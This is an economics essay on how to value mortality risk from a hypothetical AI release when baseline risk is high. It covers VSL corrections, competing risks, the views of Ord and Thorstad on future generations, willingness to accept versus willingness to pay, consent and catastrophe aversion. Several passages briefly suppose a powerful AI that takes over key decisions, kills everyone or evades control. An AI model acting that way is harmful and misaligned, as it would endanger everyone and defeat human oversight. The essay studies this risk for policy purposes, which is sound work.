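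The correction also reduces the advantage of the rich, but doesn't eliminate it. With the utility function from Pratt and Zeckhauser's example, raising a person's wealth from 50 to 100 makes her VSL 2.2 times as high at any given risk, mostly because a dollar is worth less to her. After the correction, her life counts for only 11% more, because in the example a richer life is somewhat better to live. Pratt and Zeckhauser defend this remaining difference by arguing that people who didn't know their future wealth would accept it. They expect the treatment of wealth to be the most controversial part of their proposal.

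One objection to the rule is that people behind the veil might care about more than their own expected utility. They might want to prioritize those in the greatest danger even if this saved fewer lives, as societies often do when they pay for an expensive rescue. Dockins and colleagues cite a similar argument that fairness in the distribution of risk could be part of what people agree to. The rule is also hard to apply because nobody can observe a person's marginal utility of money, and economists use WTP partly to avoid comparing it between people. For differences in risk alone, though, an analyst can approximate the correction by using the same VSL for everyone with similar wealth, as US agencies already do.

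The correction depends on differences between people. When everyone faces the same 20% risk, each person's expected marginal utility equals the average, so the correction doesn't change anyone's willingness to pay.

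## Valuing one risk when everyone shares the others

When only a few people are in danger, most of the money for protecting them comes from taxpayers who will probably survive and could have spent it on something else. Pratt and Zeckhauser therefore correct willingness to pay (WTP) to remove the dead-anyway effect before a government uses the figure. When a catastrophe threatens a whole country, every taxpayer is at risk. At a baseline risk of 20%, every resident who might pay has the same 20% chance of dying before they could spend the money.

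If money is worthless after death, a dollar keeps 80% of its value for everyone, so the correction multiplies each person's WTP by 0.8/0.8 = 1. The dead-anyway effect therefore stays in the price at any baseline that everyone shares. A government has good reason to leave it there, because a dollar left with the residents of the endangered country has a 20% chance of buying nothing for anyone.

Pratt and Zeckhauser don't discuss a danger that everyone shares, so this is an inference from their formula, but their rule for public spending supports it. When people are equally rich, a government should buy safety until the last dollar removes this much risk:

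[p × value of a dollar after death + (1 − p) × value of a dollar in life] / utility gained by surviving.

Here p is the average risk of death that remains in the population. The rule depends on this average, but not on how risk varies between people. If the average is 20% and money is worthless after death, the last dollar spent has to remove only four-fifths as much risk as it would in a population in no danger, which is equivalent to raising the value of a statistical life (VSL) by 25%.

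A shared catastrophe also makes it more realistic to treat money as worthless after death. A mother with few savings might value a dollar more if she dies, because her children would need it, but this catastrophe would kill the children too. The main exceptions are people who have relatives or support causes abroad.

Financial markets can do little to change this. Annuities work only if some of their buyers live and others die. Pratt and Zeckhauser prove that if people could buy fair insurance for every outcome, their total WTP would not depend on how a risk was distributed. But only foreigners could sell that insurance against a national catastrophe, and nobody could sell it against a global one.

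### Four prices for the same risk

When everyone already faces a high risk of catastrophe, avoiding a release can bring less benefit, because something else may kill the people the release would have killed. People can also lose less by forgoing the release, because they may die before the loss would affect them. Whether either effect applies depends on how the analyst states the added risk and on when the loss would occur.

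Suppose the baseline is 20%, and that people in no other danger would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. The released system and the other dangers are independent, the catastrophe kills either everyone or nobody, and money is worthless if everyone dies. Survivors face no further danger. The payment is too small to make anyone noticeably poorer.

| | Absolute increment of 1 in 10,000 | Conditional increment of 1 in 10,000 |
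|---|---|---|
| People give up consumption before the danger | $1,000 | $800 |
| People give up consumption that only survivors would enjoy | $1,250 | $1,000 |

An absolute increment lowers everyone's chance of survival by 1 in 10,000, whatever the baseline risk. If people pay to avoid it by consuming less before the danger arrives, they lose that consumption whether or not they survive. The benefit and cost are then the same as for people who face no other risk, so the price stays at $1,000.

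With a conditional increment, the released system kills people only in the 80% of cases where nothing else does, so avoiding the increment is worth 80% as much. If people still bear the full cost, the price falls to $800.

If people instead give up consumption that they would enjoy only after the danger has passed, they have a 20% chance of losing nothing, because they would have died first. Each dollar they give up therefore reduces their expected enjoyment by only 80 cents' worth, and they would pay $1,000/0.8 = $1,250 for an absolute increment. For a conditional increment, the benefit also shrinks by a fifth, so the price returns to $1,000.

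With a baseline of B, the four prices are $1,000, $1,000 × (1 − B), $1,000/(1 − B) and $1,000. They range from $990 to about $1,010 at a baseline of 1%, and from $100 to $10,000 at a baseline of 90%.

People who think a little more risk hardly matters because we may be doomed anyway are right about the $800 case, while those who think people in danger should value every bit of safety more are right about the $1,250 case. The patient who spends her savings on a better surgeon is in a position like the $1,250 case, because the surgeon raises her overall chance of survival and she could enjoy the savings only if she lived.

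The hypothetical release adds an absolute risk of 1 in 10,000, so its price is $1,000 or $1,250 per resident. But a developer that estimates risk by multiplying the probabilities of the steps to catastrophe gets a conditional increment. If that increment is 1 in 10,000, the baseline risk either lowers the price or leaves it unchanged. A price of $1,250 requires a more dangerous system, with a conditional increment of 1.25 in 10,000.

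The timing of the cost depends on what people lose without the release. If the main benefit is cheaper software next year, residents lose most of it before the danger has passed, but if it is new medicines in twenty years, only survivors could have used them. If the danger and the lost consumption are both spread evenly over the same period, people have about a 10% chance of dying before they would have enjoyed a given dollar. The price is then roughly $1,110 for an absolute increment and $890 for a conditional one.

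For all 340 million residents, the four prices range from $272 billion to $425 billion. The choice among published VSLs for the United States changes the price by more than the difference between those two figures.

### Competing risks

Health economists study a similar problem called competing risks, in which a person who escapes one possible cause of death remains exposed to others. Because she can die only once, she has less reason to prevent one cause when others are likely to kill her.

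Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin (1999), in *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks*, conclude from this that a programme against one disease may save more lives than its results against that disease show. People who no longer expect to die of it have more reason to protect themselves against everything else, but governments usually judge the programme by its effect on the one disease. An earlier version of the research, *Disease Complementarities and the Evaluation of Public Health Interventions*, tests the idea on vaccination against tetanus in newborns. Dow, Philipson and colleagues (1997), in *Health investment complementarities under competing risks*, report that vaccination affected other causes of death through people's behaviour, not biology.

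More recent evidence comes from Senegal, which introduced large subsidies for anti-malaria products in 2009. If malaria had discouraged parents from investing in their children's health, the subsidies should have led them to spend more of their own money on health. Rossi and Villar, in *Private Health Investments Under Competing Risks*, find that health spending in regions with malaria caught up with spending elsewhere. Cheaper malaria products also leave families with more money for other care, which could explain part of the change.

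Catastrophes that kill everyone interact in the same way, even if nobody changes their behaviour. Suppose a country faces two independent dangers, each with a 20% chance of killing everyone. The total risk is 36%. Removing either danger alone lowers the total by 16 percentage points, but removing both lowers it by 36, which is more than twice as much.

An analyst who values the dangers one at a time can therefore reject a programme that is worth its cost. Suppose removing each danger costs as much as 17 percentage points of safety are worth. Removing only one adds 16 points, so neither project is worth funding alone. Removing both adds 36 points and costs the equivalent of 34. A government that expects to remove one danger should place a higher value on reducing the other.

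Chang (2002), in *A Theory of Health Investment Under Competing Mortality Risks*, disputes part of Dow and colleagues' argument. They begin with a person who knows when each disease would kill her. If cancer would kill her at 70 and heart disease at 80, heart treatment would not extend her life until she had dealt with the cancer, so she should divide her spending to make the two dates equal. Chang shows that this reasoning fails when the dates are uncertain, because either disease might kill her first.

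If each cause of death has a constant yearly risk, life expectancy is 1 divided by the sum of those risks. A person with a 1% yearly risk of dying from heart disease and a 1% yearly risk of dying from cancer can expect to live 50 more years. Eliminating the risk from heart disease would add 50 years, raising her life expectancy to 100. If her yearly risk from cancer were 4%, eliminating the risk from heart disease would add only 5 years, raising her life expectancy from 20 to 25.

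Chang also finds that protection against one disease doesn't always encourage protection against others. A person who expects to live longer has to make her money last more years, so she may spend less on other kinds of prevention. Whether she does depends on how strongly the different kinds of prevention reinforce one another in lengthening her life.

The cancer example also shows a limit of the four prices, which assume that survivors are safe. If the danger continues, each life saved is likely to be shorter. A resident who would otherwise live another 40 years would live about 38 on average under a continuing 20% chance of catastrophe per century, and about 26 under a 20% chance per decade. If the value of survival is proportional to the years gained, the first danger lowers the price by about 4% and the second by about a third.

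For people alive today, then, it matters a great deal whether "20%" means a 20% risk this decade and little afterwards, or a 20% risk in every decade to come.

### Catastrophes that make people poorer

The amount worth paying to avert one catastrophe can also depend on the others when none of them kills anyone. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, study disasters that permanently reduce how much people consume, and find that a government can't evaluate large ones separately.

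In their simplest example, two disasters will certainly strike on a known future date unless somebody prevents them, and each would halve consumption. People care equally about consumption today and on that date. Halving a person's consumption makes each further dollar four times as valuable to her. She can prevent a disaster by giving up a fraction of her consumption on both dates.

She would give up at most 33% to prevent the first disaster if it were the only one, and 40% if the other disaster is going to happen anyway. The other disaster leaves her with less to lose, since the first would now take half of the half she has left. But it also makes her poorer, so each dollar she loses hurts more, and in this example that effect is stronger.

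Which effect is larger depends on relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly extra money loses its value as people become richer. When it is 1, as with logarithmic utility, the two effects cancel and a person would give up 29% with or without the other disaster. Above 1, a background disaster raises WTP. This example uses 2, and Martin and Pindyck note that researchers in finance and macroeconomics usually put the figure between 2 and 5.

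These disasters leave everyone alive. Replacing the second disaster in the example with a chance that everyone dies before the date gives the opposite result:

| Other danger | Most she would give up to prevent the first disaster |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| Consumption halves on the same date | 40% |
| 20% chance that everyone dies first | 31% |
| 50% chance that everyone dies first | 25% |

A background risk that would make people poorer makes their future dollars more valuable, while one that would kill them makes those dollars less likely to be useful. The 40% result therefore does not justify raising the price of the hypothetical release when the baseline consists of other risks that would kill everyone. It would be relevant if the baseline also included a risk of severe economic collapse.

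*Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) adds disasters that kill a random part of the population and leave the survivors as rich as before. It considers pandemics that arrive every 50 years on average and typically kill about 4% of people, alongside a separate danger of economic crashes. With relative risk aversion of 3, each danger raises what society would pay to eliminate the other. Society would give up about 10% of consumption every year to eliminate the pandemics, and about two-fifths of that is due to the crashes. It would give up 23% to eliminate the crashes, and about an eighth of that is due to the pandemics.

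This result, which seems to contradict the last two rows of the table, depends on how Martin and Pindyck treat the dead. They choose a utility of death that fits a VSL of seven times lifetime consumption. With relative risk aversion of 2, dying is then as bad as living on an eighth of normal consumption. A person that poor would suffer badly in an economic crash, and the model includes the same suffering for the dead. Although Martin and Pindyck say that money matters less after death, their formula makes a dollar eight times as valuable to the dead as to the living.

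If money is worthless after death, their equations give the opposite result for crashes. Society would pay less to avoid an economic crash when pandemics are more likely, because fewer people would live to experience it. Their original result could still hold for a pandemic that leaves many poor orphans, for whom money matters a great deal, but not for a catastrophe that leaves no survivors.

Martin and Pindyck's more general lesson does apply to AI, because prevention costs money whether or not a disaster is deadly. In their example with two disasters, the person would pay 40% of her consumption to prevent either one alone but only 60% to prevent both, because paying for the first leaves her too poor to pay as much again. If preventing each disaster costs 35%, either one is worth preventing, but preventing both is worse than preventing only one.

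A government can also miss the best policy if it commits to the most valuable project before considering the rest. Martin and Pindyck describe three disasters. People would give up 50% of consumption to prevent the first, and preventing it would cost 33%. They would give up 37.5% to prevent either of the other two, and preventing each would cost 20%. If the government could prevent only one disaster, it should choose the first. But the best policy overall is to prevent the other two and accept the first.

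These complications are negligible for a single payment of about $1,000 per resident, but they matter when a government makes many such decisions. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, society faces a large number of small disasters, and preventing each one costs 1.5% of consumption, although people would pay 2%. Society should prevent about 17 of them if relative risk aversion is 2, but only 6 if it is 4. Similarly, a regulator that refused releases one by one, each for a good reason, could give up more in total than the safety was worth.

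Removing one deadly risk has two opposite effects on the value of removing the next. It raises that value because more people will survive to benefit, and lowers it because people who have paid for the first removal have less money to spend on the second. The first effect matters most when the risks are large and cheap to remove, and the second when removing them takes a large share of income.

### Counting future people

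All these prices count only people alive today. A catastrophe that ended humanity would also prevent later generations from being born. Martin and Pindyck note that economists and philosophers have not agreed on the social value of a larger or smaller population. On some views, failing to create a person harms nobody, so only the deaths count, while on others, losing all future generations is the worst part of extinction.

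The philosopher Toby Ord defends the second view in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, at 1 in 6 over the next hundred years, including 1 in 10 from AI. Humanity could last for a very long time if it avoids such a catastrophe, so Ord argues that reducing the risk even slightly has enormous value.

The philosopher David Thorstad challenges this argument in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). If the risk stays high, humanity probably won't last long even if it survives this century, so surviving is worth much less than Ord's argument suggests. This weakens a common reason for spending more on reducing the risk, which is that the risk is very high.

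Thorstad's simplest model, which Ord also discusses, gives every century that humanity survives the same value v. Each century has the same risk r of extinction. If humanity survives this century, it gains v for this century, then v with probability 1 − r for the next, and so on:

v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + ... = v/r.

This has the same form as Chang's formula for life expectancy, with humanity in place of the patient. Surviving this century is worth 100v if the risk is 1% per century, but only 5v if it is 20%. The model fits human extinction better than the death of everyone in one country, because people from elsewhere could resettle an empty country. So suppose the hypothetical release threatens everyone on Earth.

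Avoiding an absolute increment of 1 in 10,000 in this century's risk is worth

0.0001 × 100v = 0.01v

at a persistent risk of 1%, but only 0.0005v at a persistent risk of 20%. The higher baseline makes the same unit of safety worth one-twentieth as much. No cell of the table of four prices comes close to that effect, since the lowest price there is only a fifth below the starting price.

A measure that removes a given share of the risk, however, is worth the same at any baseline. Halving this century's risk is worth half of v, the value of one century, and even eliminating it is worth only v. When the risk is high, halving it saves more expected lives today, but each survivor has a shorter future ahead, and the two effects cancel. A high baseline therefore lowers the value of refusing a release that adds a fixed absolute amount of risk, but not the value of a safety programme that halves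 the existing risk.

Future people still matter even at a persistent risk of 20%. Suppose people alive today have about 40 years left on average, and every year of life counts equally. At a 20% risk, surviving this century is then worth 500 years of humanity, about 12 times as much as the remaining lives of people alive today. At a 1% risk, it is worth 10,000 years, or 250 times as much. Thorstad's argument makes the future much less valuable than those who prioritize it claim, but the future still outweighs the present in this model.

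Later centuries might also be better than this one, or have more people in them. Suppose the next century is worth 2v, the one after it 3v, and so on. Surviving this century is then worth v/r², which is 10,000v at a risk of 1% and 25v at 20%. Growth makes survival more valuable at both risk levels, but it widens the gap from a factor of 20 to 400 because a safer world is more likely to reach the best centuries.

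### A time of perils

Ord doesn't expect the risk to stay this high. He thinks humanity is in an unusually dangerous period, which began when it developed weapons that could destroy it and will end when it learns to manage them. Philosophers call this idea the time of perils. Ord estimates the extinction risk from natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes, at only about 1 in 10,000 per century, so a much safer future is at least physically possible.

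If the danger lasts one century and the risk then falls permanently to s per century, surviving this century is worth v/s. This century's risk doesn't appear in the formula, so avoiding a given absolute increment has the same value whether the baseline is 1% or 20%. The table shows the value of avoiding an increment of 1 in 10,000 for different durations of the danger, with a later risk of 0.1% per century.

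| How long the danger lasts | Value at 1% per century | Value at 20% per century |
|---|---|---|
| One century | 0.100v | 0.100v |
| Three centuries | 0.098v | 0.064v |
| Ten centuries | 0.092v | 0.014v |
| Forever | 0.010v | 0.0005v |

If the danger passes within a century or so, the gap between the baselines largely disappears, and avoiding the increment at a 20% baseline is 200 times as valuable as it would be if the 20% risk were permanent. If the danger lasts for a thousand years, humanity has about a 13% chance at the 20% baseline of surviving the nine centuries after this one, so much of the gap remains.

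Thorstad accepts that a time of perils would restore the value of reducing risk, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is extremely low. In the table, the risk has to fall from 20% to 0.1% and stay there. He finds the usual reasons for expecting this unconvincing. Settling other planets would help against asteroids but much less against a hostile AI that could follow people there. As people grow richer, they might spend more on safety, but they could also gain more dangerous technology. Humanity might become wiser, but not necessarily quickly enough.

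AI offers a more specific reason to expect the danger to pass. If the main danger is that people build very powerful systems before they know how to control them, the risk might fall sharply once they learn how. Well-controlled systems might then help prevent pandemics and wars. But the same systems could invent new weapons, and keeping them under control may require continual effort instead of one solution. A high risk this century is compatible with either future, so an analyst can't choose between the models from the baseline alone.

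An analyst also doesn't have to be confident in a time of perils for it to matter. Suppose the baseline is 20%, and there is a 10% chance that the risk will fall to 0.1% after this century and a 90% chance that it will never fall. Avoiding the increment is then worth

0.1 × 0.100v + 0.9 × 0.0005v ≈ 0.0105v.

This is slightly more than it would be worth if the risk were certain to stay at 1% forever. Someone with a baseline of 1% and the same doubts about the future would get 0.019v, so baselines that differ by a factor of 20 lead to values that differ by a factor of less than 2.

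This is probably the strongest reply to Thorstad, since it is hard to be more than 90% sure about the risks of the distant future. But nearly all the value then depends on the chance of a safe future. If that chance is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10, avoiding the increment is worth about 0.0006v, little more than it would be under a permanent risk of 20%. The disagreement is then about how likely a safe future is, and there is no record of earlier civilisations from which to estimate that.

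### Whether present people are enough

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments can avoid most of this dispute. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), they apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to disasters such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI catastrophes. They conclude that preventing the deaths of a country's living citizens is enough to justify far more spending on prevention than governments do now, so an official doesn't need a view about the value of people who may live thousands of years from now.

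Shulman and Thornley also have a political reason for setting future people aside. A government that gave full weight to everyone who might ever live could demand enormous sacrifices from present citizens for tiny reductions in risk. Voters would reject such a policy, and Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments shouldn't impose it. But citizens may still care about future generations, and a government can count what they are willing to pay on those generations' behalf.

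Counting only present people also makes the price much less sensitive to Thorstad's challenge. A permanent risk of 20% per century shortens a present resident's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 38, but cuts humanity's expected future to a twentieth of its length at 1% per century. Jones's model has the same advantage because its main case leaves out future generations.

The argument works best for measures that are clearly worth their cost to people alive today, such as cheap safeguards that governments have neglected. Counting future people would only strengthen the case for those measures. The argument is less helpful when a risky release would also bring large benefits. At the OECD's VSL for the whole world, exposing 8 billion people to an added risk of 1 in 10,000 costs about $2.2 trillion. If the release would bring them $5 trillion in benefits, it passes a cost-benefit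 test that counts only people alive today. If future years of life count equally and the risk stays at 20% per century, the cost rises to about $27 trillion, and the release fails unless future people would also benefit.

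## The limits of mortality valuation for large, imposed and extinction-level risks

Estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) come mostly from how people weigh small risks to themselves, such as the extra danger of a construction job. The danger from AI may be much larger, other people impose it, and it could kill everyone at once. These differences can make the usual VSL wrong, although some of the errors are tiny for a release that adds only 1 in 10,000 to the risk.

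### Large changes in risk

At a VSL of $10 million, removing a 10% risk of death is worth $1 million a person, which is more than most people could pay. *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19* (Hammitt 2020) puts the median wealth of American households at about $95,000, most of it in their homes.

The VSL is the right price only for a small change in risk, because buying safety makes a person poorer (the high-payment effect) and more likely to survive and miss the money. Hammitt works out how quickly this lowers the price. Suppose money is worthless to her after death and her VSL is proportional to her wealth. She starts with wealth w, a chance of survival s and a VSL of V. If she pays the most she would for an increase of d in her chance of survival, she has this much left:

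w × (1 + d/s)^(−sV/w).

The formula adds up many tiny purchases, each valued at the VSL a person would have with her remaining wealth and new chance of survival. The table shows Hammitt's results for a person with a baseline risk of 1% and $60,000, about the median yearly income of an American household. In the last column, her VSL falls much faster as she gets poorer, so losing half her wealth cuts it to an eighth.

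| Cut in the risk of death | VSL × cut in risk | Most she would pay | Most she would pay if VSL falls faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $992 | $976 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $9,210 | $8,040 |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $48,600 | $31,100 |

Multiplying by the VSL is almost exact for the smallest risk reduction but gives about double the right figure for the largest. For someone facing a 10% risk, the formula predicts that she would pay practically all her $60,000 to remove it, so the $1 million that multiplication gives is about 17 times what she would pay. A rough test is to compare the multiplied price with what she can spend. If it is a tenth of that amount, it is only about 5% too high.

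How much a person would pay to remove a risk depends on what counts as their wealth. People can draw on savings to remove a one-time risk, but most must pay for protection against a continuing risk out of income. Someone who could borrow against $1.5 million of lifetime earnings would pay about $700,000 to remove a 10% risk.

Hammitt doubts that a household with a $60,000 income would spend more than $48,000 to remove a 1% risk, since households with about that income spend $18,600 a year on housing and $7,200 on food. People may limit their spending on safety to a fixed share of their budget. If that share were 20%, this household would never pay more than $12,000. But the formula could be right. In a survey that Hammitt describes, people imagined having a fatal disease and chose between treatments with different chances of a cure and of bankruptcy. On average, they valued an increase in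 the chance of a cure five times as much as an equal increase in the chance of avoiding bankruptcy. These choices were hypothetical, so they are only weak evidence of what people would do with their own money.

The correction mattered during the Covid-19 pandemic. Early projections of up to 2.2 million American deaths implied an average risk of death of about 7 in 1,000. Multiplying that risk by the VSL gives $70,000 a person, whereas the formula gives about $41,000 for someone with $60,000. *Physical distancing versus testing with self-isolation for controlling an emerging epidemic* adjusts the VSL because the risk of death in its model can change by nearly 1 percentage point in a year.

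For the hypothetical release, the error is about 1% at either baseline, because 1 in 10,000 is a small risk to each resident even though the release adds 34,000 expected deaths. The error becomes serious when an analyst values removing the entire 20% baseline risk.

### What a planner would give up to avoid extinction

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much humanity as a whole should pay to avoid extinction from AI. They imagine an AI system that does every economically valuable task better than people and takes over the most important decisions. It either kills everyone immediately or makes the economy grow much faster. A benevolent planner can remove the danger by giving up a fixed share of everyone's consumption every year, forever.

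With logarithmic utility, the planner would give up at least about 70% of yearly consumption to remove a 10% chance of extinction. This holds for all the growth rates (5% to 40% a year) and discount rates (0.2% to 5%) that Growiec and Prettner try. With growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, the share is 87.5%.

Their equations for this case reduce to a short formula:

share given up = 1 − e^(−p × (ln C + g/ρ)).

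Here p is the chance of extinction, g is the growth rate and ρ is the discount rate. C is present consumption, measured as a multiple of the level at which living is no better than being dead. In the 87.5% case, the expression in the inner brackets is about 20.8, so a 10% risk gives 2.08. If each further loss of consumption mattered no more than the first, the planner would offer 208% of consumption every year, which is impossible. Under logarithmic utility, losses matter more as people grow poorer, so the offer falls to 87.5%.

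This is less drastic than it sounds, because people would pay out of an economy that AI had made much richer. If consumption grows by 30% a year, someone who gives up 87.5% of hers will return to her present standard of living after about seven years.

The figures also imply that C is about 47,000, so life would remain better than death for someone living on one 47,000th of present consumption. If life stopped being worth living at a hundredth of present consumption, the 87.5% would fall to 77%, and the lowest result in the range would fall from 69% to 43%. These shares are still very large, but the figure of "70% or more" depends on an assumption few people would accept.

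For an added risk of 1 in 10,000, the formula gives about 0.2% of consumption a year, forever. That is equivalent to giving up about 7% of one year's consumption now, or nearly $4,000 for an average American, compared with $1,000 using the VSL. Most of the difference is because the planner counts an endless and rapidly improving future, whereas the VSL reflects what people pay to protect their own lives.

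A high baseline risk barely changes this result. Growiec and Prettner show that a constant risk of extinction from other causes has the same effect as a higher discount rate. A background risk of 20% per century would lower the 87.5% only to about 86.6%, because extinction would end the payments as well as the benefits.

Relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value, matters much more. In the model, with a discount rate of 3% and a relative risk aversion of 1 (logarithmic utility), the planner would accept up to a 45% chance of immediate extinction to get 30% growth instead of 1.75%. At 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider more realistic, the limit is 0.28%. Above 1, extra consumption can improve life only up to a ceiling, so even enormous wealth adds too little to justify a serious risk of losing everything.

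### Compensation for an imposed risk

A release imposes its risk on residents, so willingness to accept (WTA) may measure their loss better than willingness to pay. WTA has no income ceiling. Hammitt's formula also works for increases in risk. The table compares the most a person would pay for a cut in risk with the least she would accept for an equal rise, again with $60,000, a 1% baseline risk and a VSL proportional to her wealth.

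| Change in the risk of death | Most she would pay for a cut | Least she would accept for a rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $992 | $1,008 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $9,210 | $10,900 |
| 1 in 100 | $48,600 | $260,000 |

For a rise of 10 percentage points, she would require about $2.6 trillion. If her value of a statistical life (VSL) changes with the cube of her wealth instead, no sum is enough for a rise of more than about 3 in 1,000, because past a certain point more wealth doesn't improve her life enough to offset the danger.

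For a risk as small as the hypothetical release, the two measures should therefore differ by less than 2%, but surveys usually find a much larger gap. *The Willingness to Accept Value of Statistical Life* (Guria, Leung and colleagues, 2005) reports on a New Zealand survey that asked people to imagine their household had to move to one of two areas. One had the same road safety and living costs as home. The other had a 20% higher risk of death or injury on the roads but was cheaper to live in. A computer varied the saving until the respondent found it hard to choose. The survey also measured what people would pay for lower risks. The two measures differed so much that New Zealand considered using separate values for projects that make roads safer and projects that make them more dangerous.

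People tend to demand more money to accept a risk than they would pay to avoid it, possibly because safety has few close substitutes and extra money can't easily make up for losing it. In an experiment by Shogren and colleagues, the gap between the two amounts disappeared for a chocolate bar once people had practised trading, but persisted for a small risk of food poisoning. Guria and colleagues doubt that the lack of substitutes explains most of the gap, since people readily trade safety for convenience when they drive instead of taking public transport.

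Another explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one values an equal gain. A rise in risk feels like a loss of safety, so people demand more money to accept it than they would pay for an equal reduction in risk. This explanation fits the evidence better, but paying money is also a loss, so loss aversion can explain the gap only if people mind losing safety more than losing money.

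The gap could also come from the surveys themselves. Someone who thinks a risk is worth between $200 and $500 may name the lower figure as a buyer and the higher one as a seller, as if starting to haggle. Someone considering compensation may also imagine having an accident and blaming herself for taking the money. In one experiment, people named a price for drinking a harmless but foul-tasting liquid, and the gap shrank greatly over repeated auctions, mostly because they asked for less. Other auctions, for goods such as coffee mugs, showed no such trend.

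By contrast, *Willingness to Accept Equals Willingness to Pay for Labor Market Estimates* finds no gap between the two measures when the value of a statistical life is inferred from the labour market. This makes it less likely that the gap is a fixed feature of how people value their lives. But unlike workers considering a dangerous job, residents can't turn down the risk from somebody else's AI system.

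A regulator should use the higher value for a release if loss aversion reflects what people care about, but not if the gap comes from haggling or confusion. This choice could easily matter more than which official VSL the regulator uses. If residents required three times what they would pay, the price of the hypothetical release would rise from $340 billion to about $1 trillion.

Using both measures can also make a decision depend on whether the system has already been released. Suppose a release would benefit each resident by $2,000, and residents would require $3,000 to accept its risk but would pay only $1,000 to remove that risk once they were used to it. A regulator would refuse the release but would not withdraw the system after it was released. A developer could therefore gain by releasing first and letting the public adjust.

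### Whether compensation can replace consent

Some respondents in road-safety surveys say that no amount of money would make a higher risk acceptable. Guria and colleagues suggest that this may be a protest against a government that ought to be protecting people. Researchers often treat such answers as a flaw in the survey, but they may accurately express the moral view that payment doesn't justify imposing a risk without consent, just as a surgeon who operates on a patient without her permission wrongs her even if he pays her generously.

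The objection is stronger against cost-benefit analysis, because a release passes the test if those who gain could compensate those who lose, even though they normally don't. Residents also can't rely on suing for damages later, because no one would be left to bring a claim after the catastrophe.

Requiring everyone's consent, however, would rule out many ordinary activities. Drivers and airlines impose small risks on strangers who never agreed to them, and in a country of 340 million people, someone will object to any activity. Most people accept the risk from other people's driving partly because they can drive too, and partly because governments they can vote out set the rules. A company that releases a dangerous system on its own authority can't claim an elected government's approval, and many of the people it endangers may gain little from the system.

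An elected government's approval is a plausible substitute for individual consent when the danger stays within one country. It is a weaker substitute when a release threatens the whole world, because people in other countries cannot vote for that government. Growiec and Prettner note that political leaders or the heads of AI companies will probably decide whether to take such a gamble, and that these people may be unusually willing to risk extinction.

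The need for consent concerns who may decide to impose a risk, so it doesn't translate into a higher price for that risk. It also doesn't weaken as the baseline risk rises, because people already in danger from one company have not agreed to more danger from another.

### Whether extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths

Suppose 100 people live on an island. In one case, exactly one will die, chosen at random. In the other, there is a 1% chance that all of them will die. Either way, each islander has a 1% risk of death, and the expected number of deaths is one. If the islanders care only about their own survival, they would pay the same to avoid either danger, so the usual calculation treats the two as equally bad.

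Someone with catastrophe aversion would prefer the single certain death. Catastrophe aversion means giving extra weight to deaths that happen together, even if the expected number is the same. One way to include it is to raise the number of deaths in a disaster to a power slightly above 1. With a power of 1.1, the death of all 340 million residents counts about 7 times as much as the same number of separate deaths, which would raise the price of the hypothetical release to about $2.4 trillion. With a power of 1.2, those deaths together count about 50 times as much.

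There are good reasons to give some extra weight to deaths that happen together. If one person on an island dies, the others can care for her children and carry on her work, but if everyone dies, the island's language and culture end too, and nobody is left to rebuild. But these reasons support counting a large extra loss when a society can't recover, not a weight that rises smoothly with every additional death.

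Growiec and Prettner point to an evolutionary reason for the attitude. A person's family line can survive her death if she has children, but not the death of the whole population. People may therefore have evolved to be more averse to risks that everyone shares. This might explain why extinction feels worse, but it doesn't show that governments should pay more to avoid it.

Growiec and Prettner suggest using a higher discount rate to represent any extra weight on extinction. But in their results for an immediate 10% risk, raising the rate from 3% to 5% lowers the share of consumption the planner would give up from 87.5% to 81%. A higher rate can represent an exaggerated view of future risk, but not a stronger wish to avoid extinction now.

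The main objection to catastrophe aversion is that it can lead to more deaths. With a power of 1.1, a government would let about 240,000 people die in separate accidents to avoid the release's 34,000 expected deaths. The victims' families could reasonably ask why their relatives counted for less because they died alone. A shared danger is also fairer in one respect, since nobody survives at someone else's expense, and if it kills everyone, nobody is left to grieve.

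Evidence about people's attitudes doesn't settle how much extra weight catastrophic risks should get. Hammitt thinks the VSL could plausibly be higher for risks that are catastrophic, dreaded or poorly understood, but finds only weak evidence of how much higher. An analyst could reasonably leave the VSL unchanged and test how much higher it would have to be to change the decision.

The loss of future people belongs in a separate calculation. An analyst who counts it there should not also use it as a reason to give present deaths extra weight. If other reasons justify a multiplier, the same multiplier applies whether the baseline risk is 1% or 20%, because it reflects how bad the catastrophe would be, not how much the release adds to its probability.

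### Very small probabilities

Physicists had a similar debate about particle colliders, with much smaller probabilities. Around 2000, some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert ordinary matter into more of its own kind until it had consumed the Earth. The theoretical arguments against this were strong. Two groups of physicists also used the survival of the Moon and the rate at which stars explode to calculate upper limits on the risk, since natural collisions should already have triggered the same process elsewhere if it were possible.

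*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) argues that these limits were far less reassuring than the physicists claimed. One group's main limit was 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life, which allows up to 120 expected deaths in a world of 6 billion people. The other group's most cautious limit, 1 in 100,000, allows up to 60,000. In an earlier version of its paper, that group had described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving a comfortable margin of error. The hypothetical AI release adds a risk of the same size. After Kent's criticism, the group removed such descriptions and declined to judge what risk was acceptable.

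An upper limit is the highest a risk could be if certain assumptions hold. The collider's true risk may have been zero, so the limit does not mean that it was expected to kill 120 people. But a limit is reassuring only if a risk that high would be acceptable. Kent also notes that neither group calculated how likely its assumptions were to hold. If there were a 1% chance that the assumptions behind the limit of 2 in 100 million were wrong, and the risk in that case were 1 in 100,000, this possibility alone would add a risk of 1 in 10 million, five times the stated limit.

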